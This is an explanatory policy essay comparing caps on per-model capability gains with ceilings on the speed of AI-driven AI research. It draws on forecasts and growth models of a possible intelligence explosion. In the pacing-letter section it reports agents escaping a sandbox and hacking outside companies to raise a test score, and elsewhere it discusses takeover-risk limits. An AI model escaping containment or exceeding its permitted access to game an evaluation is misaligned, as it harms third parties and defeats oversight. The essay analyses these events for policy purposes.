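# Limiting how much AI speeds up AI research, instead of how large each capability gain may be

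## What a gain cap and a speed ceiling each restrict

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. The leading AI companies already use their models this way, and many of their employees expect research to speed up as the models take over more of it. A gain cap and a speed ceiling are two ways to limit this process. A gain cap limits how much more capable one model may be than the last. A speed ceiling limits how much AI assistance speeds up research or, where nobody can isolate AI's contribution, how much faster capability grows now than in some earlier period. The two rules can have the same effect when new models arrive at regular intervals, but their effects differ when the intervals change.

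### Where AI progress comes from

Companies train a large AI model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts it step by step until it performs well. The computing power used is called training compute, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. In September 2023 Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk at the AI company Anthropic. His slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, put the growth of training compute in the largest models at about fourfold a year over the previous decade. Most of that growth came from companies spending more, and a smaller part from cheaper computing power. Over the same period, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these trends raised "effective compute", which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were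 extra hardware, roughly tenfold a year.

Developers also improve a model after its main training by fine-tuning it with a short round of further training, finding better ways to prompt it, and building scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Davidson uses "software" to mean every source of progress except more computing power, which includes these improvements as well as better algorithms and data. He credited software with about half of recent progress.

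*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work of improving AI software roughly between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and look for bugs. Both depend on experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas rather than to serve customers. Large experiments can take weeks or months, and a sudden abundance of AI labour does not give a laboratory more chips to run them on. A laboratory whose researchers get three times as much done will therefore not necessarily progress three times as fast. Davidson thought this was the best objection to forecasts of very rapid progress, though not a decisive one, because researchers can run smaller experiments or concentrate on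 improvements that need little computing power.

### From coding help to self-built successors

The idea that machines might improve themselves dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than people. AI now does part of the work of building AI, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how this developed at the company. Staff wrote their own code until 2023, when they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents, which are models that act on a computer as well as answer questions, wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026 the agents could run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

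AI's progress in research has lagged behind its progress in engineering. In one project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

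In the most extreme case, a model designs and trains its successor with no human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Toner and colleagues describe other observers who see AI tools in research as a more ordinary change, like the move from paper to spreadsheets, and their workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

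A regulator could try to forbid automation beyond a certain level. A gain cap and a speed ceiling avoid the need to choose that level, because both restrict how much progress a laboratory makes, however it divides the work between people and machines.

### Two laboratories under the same cap

Both rules need a way to express capability as a number. A capability index does this by combining many benchmarks into a single score; the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is one. Given such an index, a simple identity connects the two rules:

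gain per model = speed × interval between models

Suppose the best models have been gaining 12 index points a year, and a regulator caps the gain at 6 points per model. If every laboratory releases a new model every six months, the cap limits each laboratory to 12 points a year, the same as the trend. A speed ceiling of 12 points a year would then impose the same restriction.

The interval between models can also vary. Laboratory A releases a new model every two months, and each one gains 5 points. Laboratory B releases a single model after ten months of work, and it gains 10 points.

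| | Gain per model | Interval | Speed | Speed relative to trend | Under a 6-point gain cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 5 points | 2 months | 30 points a year | 2.5 times | Complies every time |
| Laboratory B | 10 points | 10 months | 12 points a year | Equal | Breaks the cap by 4 points |

Laboratory A makes two and a half years of ordinary progress in one year without breaking the gain cap, while Laboratory B breaks the cap even though it progresses exactly on trend. Under a speed ceiling of, say, twice the trend, Laboratory A would be in violation and Laboratory B would not.

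Dividing the cap by the speed gives the longest interval that a laboratory may leave between models. At the trend of 12 points a year, the interval is six months. At 30 points a year it is 2.4 months, and at 60 it is a little over five weeks. A laboratory can therefore go as fast as it likes under a gain cap, as long as it brings out models often enough. Laboratory B could comply without changing its research at all, by finishing an intermediate model after five months and another model after ten, each with a gain of 5 points. Testers would benefit from examining the intermediate model before the more capable one, but they would not get any more time.

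There are good reasons to expect the intervals between models to shrink when research accelerates. In his talk, Davidson imagined a laboratory whose AI researchers have found enough improvements to make training 10,000 times more efficient. It could train a new model for three months and get the whole benefit, or train for one month with a third of the effective compute and still have more than 3,000 times the old efficiency. A laboratory finding improvements at that rate does better to take the shorter run and start again. Many improvements also need no full retraining. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and new scaffolding or prompts may take none. Such frequent changes make it hard to say what counts as one model, and therefore hard to apply a rule to each model.

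The release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a marked advantage in cybersecurity, alarmed governments and industry earlier in 2026. Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cannot rule out that automated research would bring capability jumps as large as the one Mythos brought every week or even every day. A gain cap that allowed Mythos would allow all of these jumps, because none would be larger.

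The same example also shows two difficulties with a speed ceiling. First, a laboratory's measured speed depends on the period over which the regulator averages. Laboratory B had nothing new for ten months and then rose 10 points at once, so it is on trend over the ten months but at ten times the trend rate over the last month alone. Second, the figure of 2.5 for Laboratory A is only an observed acceleration, the present rate of progress divided by an earlier one, and the laboratory may have sped up because it bought more chips or hired more people. The research speedup multiplier excludes these causes by comparing the present rate with the rate there would be without AI assistance, other inputs held equal. That comparison is closer to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but nobody observes the rate without AI assistance.

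### Forethought's speed limits

Davidson had already proposed a loose version of the speed limit in his 2023 talk. He said he had no firm view on the right number, but he wanted each laboratory to state how fast it could safely go with its current practices and to open that answer to criticism. The statement would go in the laboratory's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards an AI company must have before it develops more capable models. The limit could rise as the laboratory got better at finding and reducing risks. Davidson thought no laboratory was ready for progress at ten times the usual pace.

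*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that laboratories commit to a speed ceiling. Under "AI development speed limits", a laboratory would work out how fast it could safely advance its overall capabilities and promise not to go faster. Davidson argues that when progress speeds up, a laboratory has to rerun its safety tests more often and needs a quicker way to get outside review of its decisions. Its staff have less time to explore each new model, so they are more likely to miss a danger that nobody wrote a test for, and whistleblowers have less time to speak up. He also argues that a public limit would give rivals a reason not to race. Laboratories can estimate roughly how much computing power their competitors have, but they cannot see competitors' software progress,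 so a company that suspects a secret sprint may start sprinting itself.

The same note sets a danger threshold of 3X and a warning threshold of 2X, both separate from the speed limit. Davidson treats an AI system as dangerous if it could make a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A laboratory that used to halve the training compute needed for a given result every 12 months would then halve it every four, an eightfold improvement in a year. He compares that to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system. The laboratory reaches the 2X warning threshold when it has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less and AI is plausibly the reason. Davidson says it should then pause unless it has strong protections in place. Because a sudden leap could skip past 2X unnoticed, he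 adds a second warning sign, a test of whether AI can do many research tasks on its own.

The speed limit is one of those protections, and Davidson ranks it below information security, safeguards against misaligned AI, and external oversight. He applies the limit to overall capability growth, whatever drives it, whereas the two thresholds concern software progress to which AI has plausibly contributed.

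Davidson's version of the commitment would not bind a determined company for long. The company could exceed its limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", and in a close race most companies will think some rival is less careful than they are. It could also adopt a new policy with a higher limit at any time. The commitment's effect therefore depends heavily on the external oversight Davidson also proposes, which would require a responsible third party to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

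### "Pacing the Frontier"

For some years this was a discussion among specialists. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

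A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress, but they see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

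The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote, and Willison later counted 1,324. Who signed mattered more than how many, and Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's endorsement was explicitly about speed. The company wrote that the acceleration of frontier development may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it.

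A speed ceiling is one reading of what the signatories requested. They asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so, and they did not specify a ceiling or what it would limit. This restraint helped win signatures but also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, called the letter "softpedaling" and doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once self-improvement was under way. Fist and Khan take the letter's argument seriously but find "pacing" vague. They want thresholds for the research activities that pose severe risks, and leave open whether to define those activities by their speed or by the kind of capability they develop.

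In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) made the more specific demand that the laboratories negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. That month Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress by December. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

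## Deciding whether speed is the more dangerous quantity

Anyone choosing between a gain cap and a speed ceiling needs to know which quantity does more harm when nobody limits it. The argument that speed does has four steps:

1. Safety research, testing, security work and lawmaking take calendar time.
2. Risk grows when AI gains capability faster than this work can keep up.
3. Many small gains can outrun the work even if each one stays under a gain cap.
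4. A rule should therefore limit the rate of progress.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), built a policy proposal on the first two steps. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. In August, Fist and Khan had found only limited and conflicting evidence of such a speedup.

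Amodei was also alarmed by OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Unlike the worry about AI building AI, which is about speed, the worry about the swarm is mostly about how capable the agents become. Agents with those faults become catastrophic once they are capable enough, whether that takes six months or six years. Speed still matters because it determines how long companies have to remove the faults before then.

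Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei wrote this, his company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to protect whoever is ahead, although the heads of two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. Amodei's stake is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the limit, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

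### Whether safety work needs calendar time

Lawmaking is the clearest case. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He notes that within four years, models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code the big AI companies use. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) judges that AI is already moving too fast for institutions and may soon move too fast for the people who make it.

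Finding faults takes time too. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. At a slower pace, OpenAI would have had longer to find the fault before it trained stronger models with the same access. But extra time helps only if people use it to look for faults, and no one had found this one in the months before the attack.

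The main disagreement is about how much time research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Larsen and Dean (2026), his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their own plan for slowing research would gain about a year. They expect this to be too little by itself, and want governments to use the year to put a more lasting policy in place. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial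 research. Extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot shorten serial research much, because each result depends on the one before.

These estimates matter a great deal in designing a ceiling. Suppose unrestricted research would reach a dangerous level in two years, and a ceiling makes it take four. The two extra years would satisfy Amodei, but they would make little difference if the necessary research takes twenty years.

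It also matters when the extra time comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when some people were already calling for one, would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, safety researchers need capable models as well as time, and slower progress provides both, whereas an early and complete stop would provide only time.

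### When capability outruns the safeguards

The second step compares how fast capability rises with how fast safeguards improve. Suppose capability rises 12 index points a year, as in the example of the two laboratories, and safeguards improve enough each year to handle 10 more points. Nobody has a real scale for safeguards, so the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The table shows what happens in one year if AI assistance speeds up one kind of work more than the other.

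| Effect of AI assistance | Capability gained | Further capability that safeguards can handle | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 10 points | Widens by 2 |
| Doubles both rates | 24 points | 20 points | Widens by 4 |
| Doubles capability growth, speeds up safeguards by half | 24 points | 15 points | Widens by 9 |
| Doubles capability growth, triples the rate for safeguards | 24 points | 30 points | Narrows by 6 |

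The multiplier is 2 in every row except the first, yet the gap may widen quickly, widen slowly or shrink. A speed ceiling of 1.5 would forbid all three cases, including the one in which the laboratory is becoming safer. When AI doubles both rates, the laboratory reaches each level of capability in half the time but with the same shortfall in safeguards as at the old pace, so no level is more dangerous than before.

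Speed therefore makes a given level of capability more dangerous only when safeguards speed up less than capabilities do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this kind of imbalance "asymmetric acceleration" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up safety work. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers in Anthropic's supervision experiment were working on a safety problem. Davidson suggests that once AI makes research much faster, a laboratory might commit to using at least twice as much of its internal AI labour for alignment as for capabilities, measured by the computing power used to run the models. He admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and that it may be hard to separate alignment work from other work.

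Other safeguards will probably lag, because while AI can run alignment experiments around the clock, it cannot make a legislature vote or a whistleblower come forward any sooner. Physical defences may be the slowest. Fist and Khan cite research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. They worry that in some fields nobody will be able to develop or distribute defences in time, and faster progress would leave even less time to try.

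A speed ceiling affects only the capability side of the comparison. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three requirements for safe development: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. A ceiling provides the last of these. A laboratory could comply fully while neglecting its safety research. Even in the first row of the table, where AI provides no speedup, the gap widens every year.

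### Slow climbs to dangerous levels

The swarm example points to a different objection, that danger depends on how capable a model is, and slow progress eventually reaches dangerous levels too. If a model 60 points above today's could help a terrorist cause a pandemic, a laboratory gaining 30 points a year will build it in two years, and one gaining 12 points a year will build it in five. The slower laboratory gives everyone three more years to prepare, but a speed limit would not make it stop if the preparations failed.

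A limit on the level of capability would make progress stop at that level. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text. Each laboratory would promise to stay below a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its models behave. Unlike a speed ceiling, this ties capability directly to safeguards. However, a laboratory may go as fast as it likes below the limit, and could reach it before anyone has worked out how to tell whether the laboratory has met the milestone. The pressure to let it continue would then be intense.

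Some dangers do come from speed itself. Fist and Khan describe how rapid research inside a leading company would widen the gap between its private models and those available to everyone else. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. At 12 points a year, its private model is 6 points ahead of the public one, and at 60 points a year it is 30 points ahead. The delay is the same, but the larger lead gives the company far more power over its competitors and possibly over its government.

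Davidson adds that races between companies may become harder to stop. Today, companies have to wait for new chips and raise money to buy them, which slows every competitor down. Progress from software alone would remove those delays.

### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

Few people have tried to quantify the link between speed and harm. One attempt is *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an August 2025 pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They questioned eight people with experience forecasting AI, only some of whom had done technical research in the field, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events in general.

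The study defined a threefold acceleration as six years of progress in two, measured in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms. Forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least the same factor as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. At the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson estimated in 2023, six years of progress means a factor of about a million.

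In the study, a hypothetical panel of experts compares two models built with different algorithms by judging their relative economic value. Researchers have often compared models by how accurately they predict text, but this measure misses much of what later stages of training add, such as the ability to reason at length before answering.

The definition includes progress from any cause, so the forecasts are about observed acceleration, not the multiplier. But both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

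The median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. METR then asked how their forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Success on research tasks lasting about a day would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected AI to master such tasks by 2027. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

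Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about harm. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave significantly higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, and the relative increases were similar. The gap between the groups remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters thought that technical and physical barriers, and people's efforts, would prevent the worst outcomes.

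Both groups associated faster progress with more risk, which seems to support the second step of the argument, but the study cannot show how much extra harm the experts would expect from reaching the same level of capability more quickly. Their written explanations show that they generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and they expected its arrival to transform energy use. Much of their forecast was therefore about how capable AI would be. A better survey would ask how the risk differs if AI reaches the same level in two years or in six.

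Eighteen people is also a small sample, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger survey from late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Such errors suggest that the pilot's estimated chances of acceleration were too low, but they help little in resolving the disagreement about harm, because people can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how well society will cope.

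### Small steps and sudden jumps

The third step is mostly arithmetic, as the example of the laboratory that gained 5 points every two months showed. A supporter of gain caps could still reply that small steps are safe however many there are, because each one gives society a mild version of the next problem. Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with fellow researcher Ajeya Cotra. He says that keeping a danger away entirely can leave the world fragile, because if the protective measures fail, they fail all at once, and nobody has built up an "immune system" against smaller versions. If weak models spread first, defences can grow along with the models. Cotra questioned his assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would turn out well.

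Narayanan's mechanism needs time between one step and the next. Suppose the gain cap is 6 points and an evaluation takes three months. If capability rises 12 points a year, a laboratory that uses the whole allowance releases a model every six months, and the evaluators finish well before the next one. At 30 points a year, the next model arrives after 2.4 months, before they finish. At 60 points a year, two more models arrive before they finish testing the first. At the two faster rates, society meets each new problem before it has dealt with the previous one, even though the steps are no larger.

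His warning about sudden failure applies to speed ceilings too. A laboratory that discovers improvements faster than the ceiling lets it use them will build up a stock of unused improvements. If the laboratory then abandons the ceiling, or a government repeals it, the laboratory could put all of them into its next model at once.

A ceiling on speed can allow a dangerous jump even if everyone obeys it, when the jump comes after a long gap between models, as Laboratory B's did. The leap in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos could have happened in a year of ordinary overall progress, because a large gain in one skill can barely change an average over many. A cap on the size of each gain deals with this better, if the regulator also applies it to particular dangerous skills. Speed is the more dangerous quantity when new models come out in quick succession, but the size of each gain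 may matter more when they come out rarely.

### Whether the rule should limit speed

Even if speed is dangerous, regulators might do better to limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, calls the pace of AI progress an "imperfect proxy" for what people care about, which is avoiding catastrophe and reaching a good future. It proposes that the government, once ready, cap the risk that each company's work creates over a given period. Several independent assessors, with the same access as the company's employees, would estimate that risk in advance.

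As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing each company a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies each running this risk, the combined chance would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group acknowledges that this risk is enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group suggests the 1% figure because it fears that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and it thinks the US could not get below roughly 40% on its own while staying ahead of China.

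Under a risk limit, a company could lower its assessed risk by choosing a safer design, even one that needs ten times as much computing power, and it could move quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety. A speed ceiling would not take either into account. If the company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims, it should withdraw the model, because slowing down would not be enough.

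However, a risk limit works only if somebody can measure the risk. The AI Futures Project itself warned that companies would press assessors for favourable judgements, and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. By November one of its researchers was arguing against a closely related approach, in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) contends that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors' approval might then mean little. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

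Speed is a reasonable thing to limit even though it is only a proxy for danger. Speed is hard to measure, but the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder, and a limit on speed takes effect long before catastrophe is close. A regulator should still not treat a low speed as proof of safety, and should be ready to change the ceiling as safeguards improve or fail. Leicht takes roughly this view of pacing, favoring faster progress when security and resilience are strong and slower progress when institutions risk being overwhelmed.

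A ceiling on speed will also lead to deaths if it delays medical discoveries. Amodei's father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI would otherwise progress. Fist and Khan point out that a limit that only prevented a jump like Mythos from happening every day would leave room for much faster progress than today's. They also think it possible that full automation of research will only keep the current trend going. In that case, a ceiling above the trend would never slow anything down, and would require little beyond measurement. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much therefore have less reason to oppose a ceiling.

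The argument justifies a speed ceiling as one rule among several, because the ceiling would miss some dangers. The cases below assume that a regulator measures speed over a full year and caps each capability gain below the size of a Mythos-like jump.

| Case | Which rule catches it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains in rapid succession | Speed ceiling only | Each gain is under the cap, but the year's total is far above the trend |
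| One large jump after many months without a new model | Gain cap only | The jump breaks the cap, but the year's average is ordinary |
| Large jumps every few weeks | Both | Each jump breaks the cap, and together they break the ceiling |
| A slow climb to a level at which AI could help cause a pandemic | Neither | Neither rule sets a highest permitted level |
| Ordinary progress while safety research stalls | Neither | Neither rule measures safeguards |

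## Testing whether faster research would keep speeding itself up

If AI tools double the speed of research, a research speedup multiplier of 2, the acceleration may stop there. Or the faster research may produce better AI, which speeds up research again, so that the laboratory soon reaches a multiplier of 4. Each improvement in AI adds to research effort but also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

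### When a speedup stops

Suppose AI could instantly do half of the work in every research project, while people still had to do the other half. Projects would take half as long, so the multiplier would be 2. A better AI could raise the multiplier further only by taking over some of the people's work, because the AI's half already takes no time. Jones (2025) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research down.

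Even if AI does all the research and no human task holds it back, progress may still slow, because each doubling of software efficiency may take longer than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months.

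Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling now takes three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Physical limits would end the process before then, but nobody knows how many doublings would happen first.

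Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and slows down if it grows faster.

### The growth equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same contest as an equation. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

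Let A stand for the quality of AI software. The percentage rate at which A improves depends on how much research labour goes into it and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = (research labour)^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, usually because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, once the software is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

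As long as people do the research, the amount of labour depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, labour grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. A laboratory may prefer to use better software to make its AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises effective labour in the same proportion, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Replacing research labour with a multiple of A gives:

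growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant. Every time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows if λ is smaller, and stays at a constant percentage rate if the two are equal.

If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. A 15% increase is easy to overlook, but ten doublings make progress four times as fast, since 2^(0.2 × 10) is 4. The table shows how long ten doublings take for different values of λ − β if the first takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the current pace of improvement in training efficiency.

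| λ − β | Speed after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 15 times as fast | 1.5 years |
| 0.2 | 4 times as fast | 2.2 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 3.8 years |
| −0.2 | A quarter as fast | 7.6 years |

The equation also shows why a one-time improvement speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a laboratory doubles its workforce once and then holds it constant. The growth rate of A doubles immediately, but by the time A itself has doubled, ideas are twice as hard to find and the growth rate is back to its original level.

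### Estimates from past research

Nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI does all the research, so the estimates come from fields where people did the research. Researchers usually estimate r, which is λ divided by β. This is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress speeds itself up if r is above 1.

Forethought took most of its estimates from Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation), 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and most gains in what models can do. Eth and Davidson added a rough allowance for both and guessed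 that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory that gets no new chips, because past software improvements came while computing power was growing quickly and may have depended on that growth. With r in that range, progress could either speed up or fade.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range, for language models, is entirely above 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If those values held and nothing else slowed research, fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

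The 17-month estimate is less certain than the conclusion that progress would speed up. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were exactly 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

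Other errors could also change the direction of the result. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias r either way. Existing estimates also measure how much compute developers need to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one needs to operate. The equation also leaves out data and the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether research labour can replace experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive.

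The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to build each new system before it can benefit from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one round of improvement the "generation time". He proves that the infinite growth in the simple model is impossible if this time cannot fall below some minimum, such as the length of a training run. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each round took two months, and the six rounds in a year made software 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 times better, the year's total improvement would be about 5,000-fold. Even long training runs, therefore, may not leave society with time to adapt.

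### While people still do part of the work

People still do part of AI research, so the equation for full automation does not yet apply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a laboratory in which AI takes over more of the tasks but never all of them. The acceleration sustains itself in this model only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck, and also gets more efficient at the tasks it already does. Without those efficiency gains, the laboratory would spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks without getting more work out of the chips.

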